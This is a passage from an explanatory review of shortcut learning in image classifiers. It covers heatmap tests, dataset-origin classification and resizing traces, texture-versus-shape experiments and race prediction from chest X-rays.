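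Attri-Net, a network built to be interpretable, had the best overall results. It produces a map for each disease and then makes its prediction from those maps, so the explanation is part of the calculation. It was the only method that marked the bright lines in a way people could recognize. However, it can't be used to audit an existing classifier because it has to replace the classifier. The gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, did poorly. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the signal, much like the false alarms on the hospital tag.

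The disagreement with the 2022 study arises partly because Adebayo and colleagues tested neither SHAP nor LIME, and partly because the two studies used different pictures. Sun and colleagues scored only X-rays where they knew the signal could change the model's answer, while the engineer in the 2022 scenario may never look at such an X-ray. A different version of SHAP also performed best in the bird experiments, so its advantage on small, visible marks is fairly well supported. Neither study shows that SHAP would help with a tint or a blur over the whole picture.

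### Adding up results by named part

A shortcut that occurs in only some pictures is easy to miss when people look at heatmaps one at a time. In 2024, Hinns and Martens proposed counterfactual frequency (CoF) tables, which combine results from many pictures. Software divides each picture into named segments, such as "rock" or "watermark", and edits them one by one. The table records how often editing each kind of segment changes the classifier's answer.

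Hinns and Martens's simplest test used handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, with one color for each digit. Changing the background to the next digit's color changed the model's answer every time. They argue that a heatmap would probably have highlighted only the background. The table also shows that the background's color mattered, because the edit changed nothing else. However, someone had to choose that edit, and a table based on a different one could have failed to reveal the color's effect.

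Two tests on photographs show how much the choice of edit matters. A network trained on pictures of people climbing, diving and doing other sports scored 99 percent on its training pictures and 21 percent on test pictures with different surroundings. For climbing, the team blurred one segment at a time, and rock accounted for 46 percent of the changed answers. Blurring rock removes both its texture and its detail, so the result shows that rock mattered but not which of its properties did. In the other test, the team used an image generator to replace the water around rowing boats with grass, which changed a standard ImageNet classifier's answer for about 70 percent of the water segments. But the generator sometimes altered the rowers' faces or added text, and a changed face might also affect the answer.

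The tables did well on a rare, localized shortcut. The team put watermarks on 10 percent of the horse pictures in a set of horse and zebra pictures. Removing a watermark changed the model's answer in only 1.2 percent of all pictures, which would be easy to overlook. But it changed the answer in 24.5 percent of the pictures where the software had found a watermark, the highest rate for any common segment.

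A year later, Hinns and Martens built a similar table from ordinary heatmaps, without editing the pictures. Their Segment Attribution Tables average the heatmap's scores inside each named segment and then combine the averages across pictures. This time they trained a series of networks, varying the proportion of zebra pictures that had a watermark in a random corner. The watermark stood out in the table once about 15 percent of the zebra pictures had one, while test accuracy, the usual check, changed little until the proportion passed 25 percent.

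However, the team itself had put "watermark" on the list of twelve segments. The segmentation software also has to find the signal. When Adebayo and colleagues ran several segmentation algorithms on their own pictures, the algorithms isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25 percent of cases and were ineffective for the stripe and the blur. Newer software that searches for whatever the user names should do better with tags. But a pink tint or a trace of compression is not a segment, so its effect would be divided among the eyes, the mane and the grass.

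### Telling localized shortcuts from diffuse ones

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which is meant to measure how strongly a network relies on a shortcut and show whether that shortcut is localized or diffuse (spread over many parts of the picture). OSCAR does not need names for the parts of a picture.

OSCAR compares three networks. In the experiment with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the network under test learned to recognize blond hair from pictures of 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men who were not blond, 25 blond men, and 25 women who were not blond. It could therefore use a person's gender as a shortcut. A second network learned the same task from more balanced data, and a third learned to recognize gender. OSCAR divides each heatmap into a grid, ranks the cells by importance, and takes each cell's median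 rank over all test pictures.

They then used the balanced network's ranking to predict the first and third rankings, subtracted the predictions, and correlated what was left. A high correlation means that the network under test uses the same parts of the image as the gender network, beyond what the task itself would explain. For faces, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the network and the grid. For chest X-rays, where fluid around the lungs went together with the patient's sex, it was between 0.76 and 0.92. The correlations fell when the team made the training data more balanced, as they should if they measure reliance on the shortcut.

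The correlations fell below zero on faces and toward zero on X-rays. Achara and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a sign of localized cues and the second as a sign of diffuse ones. The maps of each cell's contribution are consistent with this interpretation. They concentrate on the lower part of the face but spread widely over the chest, where the shadow of breast tissue may be one of the cues.

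They also tried to repair the networks by weakening the cells that OSCAR had linked to the shortcut. On faces, this raised one network's accuracy for its worst-served group from 21 to 75 percent. The same repair using shuffled maps left it at 21 percent on average, which is good evidence that OSCAR had found the right places. On the X-rays, the repair raised that accuracy from 26 to 30 percent for one network and slightly lowered it for another.

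The evidence for distinguishing localized from diffuse shortcuts is weaker. The researchers controlled how often sex and disease went together, but they did not plant the visual cue itself, so nobody knows where it was. They concede that they can't be certain the X-ray shortcut is diffuse. Fluid around the lungs varies in position, which could blur the balanced network's ranking and spread out the result. Their second type of network also seemed to use more localized cues on the same X-rays, and its correlation became slightly negative. Even if the test could reliably identify a shortcut as diffuse, it would not show whether the cue was tissue shadow, brightness or sharpness. OSCAR also requires labels for the suspected attribute, so it can test for a suspected reliance on sex or gender but can't reveal an unsuspected reliance on the camera.

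### Signals that cover the whole picture

Most of these experiments do not test image-wide shortcuts, even when the planted signal is a blur or a change of color. Adebayo and colleagues blurred only the background, and note that all three of their signals are localized, which makes the right answer easy to define. Zhou and colleagues required every signal to affect only part of the picture, and confined the change of hue to a stripe and the darkening to a circle. A heatmap could therefore pass the test by marking the right area without showing what had changed there.

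The restriction follows from how they score the heatmaps. If the signal covers the whole picture, every heatmap falls entirely inside the right region, so even random speckle gets a perfect score. Testing heatmaps on a tint or on compression traces requires a measure that doesn't depend on location.

Cardozo and colleagues have such a measure, the Explainer Divergence Score. They train a second network to predict from a heatmap whether the classifier relies on a shortcut. The score is this network's accuracy on heatmaps from classifiers it has not seen before, and guessing would give 0.5. The classifiers had to recognize shapes in two collections of simple computer-generated images, one of flat shapes and one of three-dimensional scenes. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe, and image-wide random noise, added to every pixel. For each signal, the team trained 100 classifiers with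 the shortcut and 100 without it, and kept 30 of each for the final test.

With integrated gradients, the judge was right more often than chance for every signal.

| Signal | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Noise on every pixel | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The scores stayed above chance even for pictures that lacked the signal and came from classes that had never contained it. In the three-dimensional scenes, the judge was still right on at least 98 percent of those pictures, although the heatmaps had no obvious feature that a person could have used. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps often contain substantial information about shortcuts in a form that people cannot see. This qualifies the pessimistic result of 2022, which depended on comparing heatmaps by visual similarity.

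However, the judge had a large advantage over a human auditor. The team trained it on 140 classifiers with known answers, half of which had the same shortcut it later had to detect. An auditor with one finished model and no idea what might be wrong has nothing comparable to learn from. The judge also outputs only a yes or no, so it might detect that a classifier uses noise without giving anyone a reason to suspect noise. The team had also used very simple images and adjusted the strength of the signals to make the classifiers rely on them as much as possible. A faint color cast in real photographs could be much harder to detect.

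## What networks learn when asked which dataset an image came from

Experiments with planted shortcuts do not show whether ordinary image collections contain similar ones. Dataset-origin classification, which means training a network to identify which collection an image came from, can help answer this. If the network succeeds on images it was not trained on, the collections must differ in some way it can detect. Such a difference can become a shortcut, like the pinker skin in the cancer clinic example.

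The method began as a game called "Name That Dataset". In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 pictures from each of twelve collections used in object recognition and trained a simple linear classifier on them. It identified the right collection for 39 percent of new pictures, compared with 8 percent by chance. Some of this is unsurprising, since some collections had more city scenes and others more single objects. But when they cropped pictures from five collections to show only the cars, a classifier still got 61 percent right, compared with 20 percent by chance. The cars themselves differed between collections, with mostly side views in Caltech101 and many racing cars in ImageNet.

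The differences between collections also affected ordinary tasks. When the task was finding pictures that contain a car, the average score fell from 53.4 out of 100 on the collection used for training to 27.5 on the others. People could recognize the collections too. Most members of the two labs got more than 75 percent right when they matched each collection with its three most distinctive pictures.

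### Three web collections that people can barely tell apart

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three much larger and more varied collections. YFCC contains 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC contains 12 million from around the web, and DataComp contains a billion from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A network trained on a million pictures from each identified the source of 84.7 percent of new pictures, compared with 33 percent by chance.

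Twenty researchers tried the same task and averaged 45.4 percent accuracy. They could browse labeled examples for as long as they liked, yet only two got more than half right. A network with 7,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 27 million in the main network, reached 72.4 percent.

To check that networks don't find differences where none exist, Liu and He drew three sets of pictures at random from YFCC alone. Networks could memorize which training picture belonged to which set, but they did no better than chance on new pictures. The differences between the real collections must therefore be general, and they can be very subtle. ImageNetV2 is an attempt to repeat the exact procedure behind ImageNet's test pictures, yet a network told the two sets apart 81.8 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance.

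To test whether the networks were detecting traces of file compression or similar processing, Liu and He altered all the pictures, then trained and tested new networks on the altered versions. Accuracy was still 80.2 percent after strong random color changes, 78.1 percent after heavy blurring and 75.1 percent after adding strong noise. They concluded that the networks use more than low-level traces, but acknowledged that it was still largely unclear how the datasets differ.

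### What stays predictable when most of the picture is gone

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) investigated this in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* by removing all but one kind of information from the pictures and training a new network on each transformed version of the same three collections. With unaltered pictures, their network reached 82.0 percent accuracy, slightly below Liu and He's because they trained it for less time.

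| Transformation | What it keeps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 82.0 |
| High-pass filter, in gray | Edges and fine texture | 79.2 |
| Encoding as a smaller set of numbers and reconstruction | Content, with some fine detail lost | 77.4 |
| Object outlines | Shapes, without the kinds of object | 73.2 |
| Depth map | Estimated distance of each point | 73.1 |
| Edge detector | Places where brightness changes abruptly | 71.0 |
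| Low-pass filter, in gray | Broad shading | 70.4 |
| Segmentation map | Kind of object at each pixel | 69.8 |
| Paragraph-long caption | A detailed description in words | 66.1 |
| One-sentence caption | A short description in words | 63.8 |
| Labeled object boxes | Names, positions and sizes of objects | 61.9 |
| Pixels in random order | The colors, without their arrangement | 52.2 |
| Average color | One color for the whole picture | 48.5 |

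A network can still predict which dataset an image came from when it sees only outlines or boxes labeled with object names. Given only a list of the objects in the picture, it is right about 52 percent of the time. The datasets differ in content. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has many products on plain white backgrounds. They also differ in image-wide properties. YFCC's pictures are darker overall, and a network that received only the average color of each picture did slightly better than the researchers who saw whole pictures.

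Zeng and colleagues also cut the pictures into patches and shuffled them. With patches only 16 pixels wide, accuracy was almost as high as with intact pictures. The networks therefore don't need the layout of a scene, or even a whole object, to identify the source dataset.

The team also drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for the network trained on unaltered pictures. The maps highlighted a herd of elephants, a table and chair, and a pen, which the team took as a hint that the network uses objects. As with the red cars, a network that used the fine texture of those objects could produce the same maps. Processing traces may also be easiest to detect on objects. In *Dissecting Image Crops*, Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) trained a network to tell which part of a photograph a small patch came from, largely using faint lens flaws. It did well on patches full of edges and poorly on smooth ones. If a dataset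 classifier relied on comparable traces, a heatmap could easily highlight the elephants and leave out the sky.

Each accuracy in the table comes from a new network, so it measures how much information about an image's origin survives a transformation. It doesn't show how much the network trained on ordinary pictures relies on that information.

### Traces of a picture's original size

Oddly, a network with 7,000 parameters can beat researchers at a task that seems to require understanding what the pictures show. This led Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, to look for a simpler signal, and they found one in the pictures' original sizes, which differ between the collections. Resizing a picture leaves traces of its original size. Liu and He had resized every picture before the network received it, and reasoned that the network could not directly use the original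 size.

If software enlarges a row of three pixels, (0, 1, 0), by inserting the average of each neighboring pair, the result is (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). Each inserted pixel is halfway between its neighbors, whatever the picture shows, and in this example the largest difference between neighbors falls from 1 to 0.5. A large photograph shrunk to the same size can still contain differences of 1. A network could therefore estimate an image's original size from its sharpness and from regularities between neighboring pixels, both of which are image-wide properties.

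Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks of different designs to tell images from YFCC, CC and DataComp apart, and the networks reached 84 to 87 percent accuracy. Most of the misclassified images had sizes common in more than one dataset. This is only a correlation, so the team ran three further tests.

The trained networks first classified 1,000 computer-generated textures that showed nothing recognizable. When the textures measured 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned 746 to 831 of them to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a typical size for CC, the networks assigned 493 to 571 to CC and only 226 to 260 to DataComp. This is good evidence that the networks respond to size, not just to a resemblance between artificial patterns and the digital graphics in DataComp. It doesn't show how much size matters in a photograph, which contains many other clues.

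In the next test, the team shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to the usual 224 by 224, so that the last step was the same for all. Accuracy fell from 84–87 percent to 68–72 percent. Part of this drop may have occurred because shrinking a picture also destroys detail that shows what is in it. Accuracy was still more than twice chance, although the team notes that the procedure does not remove the traces completely.

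The last test used what the team calls residual images. They resized each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, returned it to its original size and subtracted one version from the other, which leaves only what resizing changed. Networks trained on these residuals reached 88 to 89 percent accuracy, higher than with the pictures themselves. The residuals can still show outlines of objects, because resizing mainly damages edges and fine detail. The procedure may also exaggerate the signal. A picture smaller than 224 pixels loses almost nothing when resized, so its residual should be nearly blank, which would reveal that the picture is small.

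To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabeled pictures. DINOv2 converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, which are usually similar for pictures with similar content. Software then sorted the pictures into three groups using only these features. With the best possible matching of groups to collections, only 47 percent of the pictures were in the right group. The same method grouped 82 percent of pictures correctly in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten kinds of objects. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the accuracy of trained classifiers suggests.

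### Content or traces

The captions are the best evidence that size does not explain everything. A caption contains no pixels, so it cannot carry traces of resizing, yet a classifier can identify the source from one sentence 63.8 percent of the time. The captioning model may describe a tiny, blurry picture in less detail, so captions could still contain some information about size. But that seems unlikely to account for most of a 30-point lead over chance. The 47 percent from clustering therefore probably understates how much the collections differ in content.

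Outlines should not carry resizing traces the way photographs do, so the 73.2 percent accuracy on them also seems to suggest that networks use content. But outlines are weaker evidence than captions, because Zeng and colleagues drew them before the final resizing. If each line was one pixel wide at that point, enlarging a small picture would thicken its lines and shrinking a large one would thin them. A network could then infer the original size from line thickness.

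Liu and He's experiments give two more reasons to think content matters. Their network still reached 78.4 percent accuracy on pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking pictures that far should remove much of the blur left by enlarging small ones. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of a network that had learned only to identify the source. It picked the correct one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes 27.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent when the features came from a network with random weights. Traces of size alone would hardly help a classifier distinguish so many kinds of object.

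Results from DINOv2's features are also consistent with either explanation. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that uses the features while DINOv2 stays unchanged. The probe identified the source 67 percent of the time, far more often than clustering did. It might be detecting differences in content that clustering missed, or traces of size.

In one experiment, the team enlarged DataComp pictures with software that adds plausible detail, then compared them with the originals, which had the same content. Clustering separated the two sets no better than chance (50.01 percent), while the linear probe was right 76.61 percent of the time. The probe can detect processing even in features that are supposed to represent content. The team considers it an advantage that clustering missed this difference, because the difference had nothing to do with content.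 But clustering groups pictures by their largest differences, such as indoors versus outdoors, so it could just as easily miss a real but minor difference in content.

Some results fit both explanations. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and accuracy exceeded 80 percent in 16 of them. The other four all included both DataComp and LAION. Both collections filter pictures from Common Crawl in similar ways, so they have similar content, but their distributions of image size are also similar.

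Zeng and colleagues trained an image generator on each collection, and a network correctly identified which generator had made a picture 77.6 percent of the time. This doesn't establish that the collections differ in content, because generators can copy processing traces as well as content, even though every pixel is new. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) describes a generator trained on JPEG-compressed pictures that reproduced the compression artifacts in its own.

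Both explanations are probably partly right. The texture test shows that trained networks respond to size, and the captions show that the collections differ considerably in content. Nobody has measured how much each contributes to the original 84.7 percent accuracy. The accuracies can't simply be divided up, because a small picture of a product on a white background carries both signals.

### Compression and camera traces in general-purpose networks

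A dataset classifier is trained to find differences between collections. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for traces of such differences in networks trained for other purposes. They tested 47 visual encoders, networks like DINOv2 whose features other software uses as a starting point. They processed ordinary pictures in different ways and trained linear probes to recognize the processing from the encoders' features.

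The traces were strongest in encoders trained to match pictures with text, such as CLIP. Probes on the best of these encoders could identify which of six JPEG settings, three sharpening levels and three resizing levels had been used more than 80 percent of the time. These changes are often too subtle for people to notice. Encoders trained without labels or text, including DINOv2, generally retained the least of this information.

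Recognizing the camera was harder. Certain cameras might be popular for certain subjects, so the team covered the central 95 percent of each photograph to hide the subject. Probes on all the picture-and-text encoders still identified the manufacturer from the remaining border more than 20 percent of the time, and more than 30 percent for some encoders, compared with 11 percent by chance.

Ramos and colleagues then tested whether the traces can interfere with recognizing objects. They gave each test picture the most common label among the pictures with the most similar features. In one version, pictures of other classes had the same JPEG setting as the test picture, while pictures of its own class had a different one. This considerably reduced accuracy for some encoders. When the team assigned the settings at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all the pictures had the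 same setting, so the harm depends on a link between processing and class.

The type of camera also affected how well encoders matched images. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, then searched for the counterpart of each photograph. Some encoders found it almost every time when the other pictures in the search came from a different type of camera than the query. When those pictures came from the same type as the query, the success rate could fall below 85 percent. Encoders sometimes rated a different scene taken with the same type of camera as more similar to the query than the same scene taken with the other type.

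The encoders probably differ partly because many of those trained without labels learn from randomly recolored and blurred pictures, which teaches them to ignore such changes. A CLIP-style encoder trained this way retained much less information about how an image had been processed. This can't be the whole explanation, since SigLIP, another picture-and-text encoder, retains less information about JPEG compression even though it wasn't trained this way.

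### Detecting a signature and using it

None of these experiments shows that a classifier trained for another task uses a collection's signature. Training a network to identify an image's source rewards it for finding any difference between collections. A classifier trained for another task may not use that difference, just as it may not use a planted shortcut. The nearest-neighbor test comes closer, but Ramos and colleagues created the link between compression and class themselves. Their method also compares all the features at once, whereas a trained classifier can learn to ignore some.

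Signatures can correlate with labels. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes a study that trained networks on small, seemingly blank pieces of background, one cut from each picture in several object-recognition collections. The networks classified these pieces correctly more often than chance in every collection. A network trained on whole pictures could use the same background signal, but does not have to.

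High accuracy at identifying an image's dataset doesn't show what kind of feature the network used. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network told four collections of chest X-rays apart with almost perfect accuracy, compared with 25 percent by chance. The network may have used differences in scanners or image processing, which would affect the whole picture, or text on the films, which is localized and might well show up in a heatmap.

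Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, studied dataset signatures alongside a medical task. They used breast X-rays from a Canadian screening program, where 149 of 5,997 exams were suspicious, and from two public collections that contain only abnormal cases. Even after they prepared all the images identically and cropped away the background, including labels and markers, a linear probe identified the source almost perfectly.

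They then trained a classifier to recognize suspicious exams, with and without extra abnormal cases from the public collections. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random suspicious exam above a random normal one. On the screening program's own exams, adding the extra cases lowered the AUC from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644.

A shortcut could explain this decline. All the normal exams came from the screening program, so during training any sign of an outside source predicted an abnormality. The test exams had no such sign. But the outside cases also differed in other ways. Most were obvious cancers instead of the subtle findings typical of screening, and one collection consisted of scanned film. The team also tested the classifiers on sets that included abnormal cases from the outside collections, where a classifier could score very well just by recognizing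 the source. Performance improved only modestly and never exceeded that of the classifier trained on screening data alone, which is hard to reconcile with a classifier that relied mainly on the source.

Showing that a task classifier uses a signature requires altering the signature and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) tested detectors of AI-generated images this way and found that they were much more likely to classify a generated image as natural after JPEG compression.

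## Changing texture, color or frequency and measuring the effect

A researcher can test whether a classifier relies on a property by changing that property, keeping the rest of the image as similar as possible, and measuring how the output changes. For example, if a skin-lesion classifier becomes more confident about melanoma whenever a photograph is made pinker, it uses tint. The researcher chooses the property in advance and can choose one that covers the whole image.

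Researchers can run this test in two ways. They can alter only the test images and give them to an already trained network, which shows how much that network depends on the property. Or they can alter the training images too and train a new network, as Zeng and colleagues did with the web collections, which shows only how much useful information survives the change.

### What each operation removes

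Most operations also damage something they were not meant to touch.

| Operation | Intended effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | Removes color | Erases borders between areas that differ only in color |
| Hue shift | Replaces the usual colors | Can create colors that never occur, such as green skin |
| Patch shuffling | Breaks up shape | Adds straight edges where patches meet |
| Edge-preserving smoothing | Removes fine texture | Weakens faint edges |
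| Low-pass filter or blur | Removes fine detail | Softens outlines along with texture |
| High-pass filter | Removes broad shading | Removes mean brightness and even tints |
| Style transfer | Replaces the texture | Changes colors and adds small shapes |

A row of eight pixels shows how low-pass and high-pass filters split an image. The row (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5) has a fine stripe and is brighter on the right. Replacing each pair of neighbors with its average gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6), a crude low-pass version that keeps the shading but loses the stripe. Subtracting this from the original leaves the high-pass version, (0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1), which keeps the stripe but is no longer brighter on the right.

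In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured how much texture and shape five smoothing filters preserved in 800 ImageNet photographs. They scored texture by local variation in brightness and the amount of high-frequency content left, and shape by how well the edges matched those of the original. The bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with nearby pixels of similar color, kept 52 percent of the texture and 80 percent of the shape. Gaussian blur kept 35 percent of the texture and 66 percent of the shape. Every filter that removed more than half of the texture also removed at least a third of the shape.

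Cutting the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the patches preserved 18 percent of the shape and, by these measures, all of the texture. But the scores are capped at 100 percent, so they would not reflect the extra edges that shuffling creates.

### Pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another

The best-known test of this kind examined many researchers' assumption that convolutional networks, which are built from layers of filters, recognize objects by shape, as people do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed texture from pictures of objects. Networks trained on ImageNet did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on pictures reduced to their edges. However, the networks had never seen such pictures during training, so they may have failed because the pictures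 were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked texture.

The team therefore made cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture point to different objects. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, for example to give a cat the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images from objects and textures that all four networks in the test had recognized when shown separately. The networks and ten people then sorted the images into 16 categories. The team told the people that there was no right or wrong answer.

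The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

If a network classifies 100 images and its answers match the shape in 20, the texture in 60 and neither in 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25 percent. The measure excludes answers that match neither cue. In the actual experiment, these made up a substantial share because many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognize.

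People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent. The four networks, all designed between 2012 and 2015, scored 42.9 percent (AlexNet), 31.2 percent (GoogLeNet), 22.1 percent (ResNet-50) and 17.2 percent (VGG-16).

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 percent. It also did well on ordinary photographs, with the right class among its top five guesses 82.6 percent of the time. The standard ResNet-50's top-five accuracy on the repainted pictures was only 16.4 percent. The team concluded that the preference for texture came from ImageNet and not from the network's design. If texture is enough to get the labels right, training does little to make a network learn anything else.

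### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to the cue-conflict test for several reasons. The "textures" also contained color and small shapes. For man-made objects, a texture picture often showed many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles, so it included their outlines. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, which gave it a larger area than the shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed object outlines, which may have biased them toward shape.

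The team instead weakened one cue at a time, without making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from an alphabetical list of names. The team shuffled a three-by-three grid of patches to disrupt global shape (the arrangement of an object's large parts) and a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape (the form of the parts themselves). They weakened texture with a bilateral filter and removed color by converting the pictures to gray. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

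| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

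Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy the most for every network and for people. With basic training, ResNet-50 kept about 80 percent of its accuracy when texture was weakened but only 28 percent when local shape was disrupted. A modern training recipe more than doubled the 28 percent figure without changing the network's design. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias, and that the cue-conflict test may have measured their reliance on local shape instead.

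Shuffling removed about 82 percent of the shape by the team's measure, while the bilateral filter removed about 48 percent of the texture, so part of the difference between the two columns may reflect how much of each cue was left. Comparing networks within a column is safer, although some modern training recipes alter pictures in ways that resemble the test. Covering random blocks of the training pictures, for example, may make a network better at handling shuffled patches.

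CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, came closest to people on local shape and roughly matched them on global shape. The team suggests that learning from text makes a network more likely to use a picture's meaning instead of low-level cues. But DeiT, a network of the same size that learned without text, kept 73.0 percent of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, so CLIP's advantage over the best picture-only networks is small. Burgert and colleagues also cite *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that vision-language models use shape more as people do. In the suppression test, CLIP chose among fixed classes, so the result may not hold for chatbots that describe pictures or answer questions about them.

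### How both results can be right

A cue-conflict image shows which cue a network follows when two cues point to different classes, while suppression shows how well it performs without one of them. The same network can favor texture in the first test and depend on shape in the second.

Suppose a network adds up evidence for each class and needs more than 3.5 points to choose one. In an ordinary picture of a cat, shape contributes 4 points to "cat" and texture contributes 3. The network is still right when texture is removed, because shape alone gives "cat" 4 points, but it fails when shape is removed and only 3 points remain. By the suppression test, this network relies on shape. If the cat is then given an elephant's skin that also covers the background, texture counts twice. "Elephant" gets 6 points and "cat" gets 4, so the network classifies the picture as "elephant", and by the cue-conflict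 test it is biased toward texture.

The two teams also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that training can greatly change which cues a network uses, and neither thinks the network's design fixes this preference. Some of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a pattern of repeated bottles as texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would say it contains local shape.

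Which test for shortcuts to use depends on what might go wrong. If the lighting at a new clinic makes harmless lesions look pink, the tint will point to melanoma while the lesion's shape points the other way. A conflict test imitates that situation. If the new clinic's camera removes the pink cast, the network loses a cue it had during training, which is closer to what a suppression test imitates.

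### Natural, medical and satellite pictures

Suppression works on any picture, whereas cue-conflict images need objects with recognizable outlines and so are hard to make for tissue samples or farmland. Burgert and colleagues applied suppression to five collections each of natural, medical and overhead remote-sensing images, using the same ResNet-50 design throughout. Because the collections differ in number of classes and difficulty, the researchers rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on unaltered pictures counts as 1. If guessing gives 50 percent and the network gets 90 percent on the originals and 70 percent on gray versions, the rescaled score is (70 - 50)/(90 - 50), or 0.5.

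Networks for natural images relied most on local shape, and suppressing color or texture hurt their performance little. Networks for remote sensing depended more on texture than those for natural or medical images, probably because fields and residential areas look like textures from above. Removing color also hurt them a surprising amount. It usually did serious harm to medical networks too, though results varied between datasets, and chest X-rays were unaffected because they are already gray. Weakening texture affected networks that classified tissue samples or blood cells more than those that classified skin lesions or retinas.

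Color has diagnostic value in skin lesions and stained tissue, so a medical network whose performance drops sharply when color is removed has not necessarily learned a shortcut. The test cannot distinguish reliance on the redness of inflamed skin from reliance on the pink cast of a camera, so someone still has to decide whether the network should use the property.

### Recognizing race from X-rays

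Suppression is harder when nobody knows which property to suppress. For *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. The AUC for Asian, Black and White patients was about 0.98 on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from collections the networks had not been trained on. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and from disease labels alone, at most 0.61.

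The team drew Grad-CAM heatmaps but called them "non-contributory" because no region consistently explained the predictions. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, adds that five radiologists examined the maps. Covering the highlighted regions lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above.

The heatmaps were unhelpful partly because the clues to race are spread across the X-ray and many of them are redundant. Banerjee and colleagues divided each X-ray into nine equal cells. Networks trained with any one cell blacked out still had an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 for distinguishing White patients from others. Networks trained on only one cell, enlarged to full size, reached 0.87 or 0.88 with a cell from the top row and 0.60 with the bottom center cell.

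They are spread across spatial frequencies as well. To filter an X-ray, the team converted it to a map of its frequencies, with the lowest at the center. They deleted everything outside a circle to get a low-pass version, or everything inside it to get a high-pass version, and converted the result back to a picture. They then trained new networks on the filtered X-rays. With low-pass filtering, performance dropped sharply only when the circle's diameter was down to about 10, which left a very blurry picture. With high-pass filtering, performance remained high for diameters up to 100, although by then the team's radiologists could not tell that the picture was an X-ray.

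Narrow bands of frequencies were also enough. The table, from the earlier version, gives the AUC for White patients when only the frequencies between two circles were kept. With all frequencies kept, the AUC was 0.94.

| Diameters of the inner and outer circles | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 and 25 | 0.86 |
| 25 and 50 | 0.86 |
| 50 and 75 | 0.87 |
| 75 and 100 | 0.85 |
| 100 and 125 | 0.84 |
| 125 and 150 | 0.75 |

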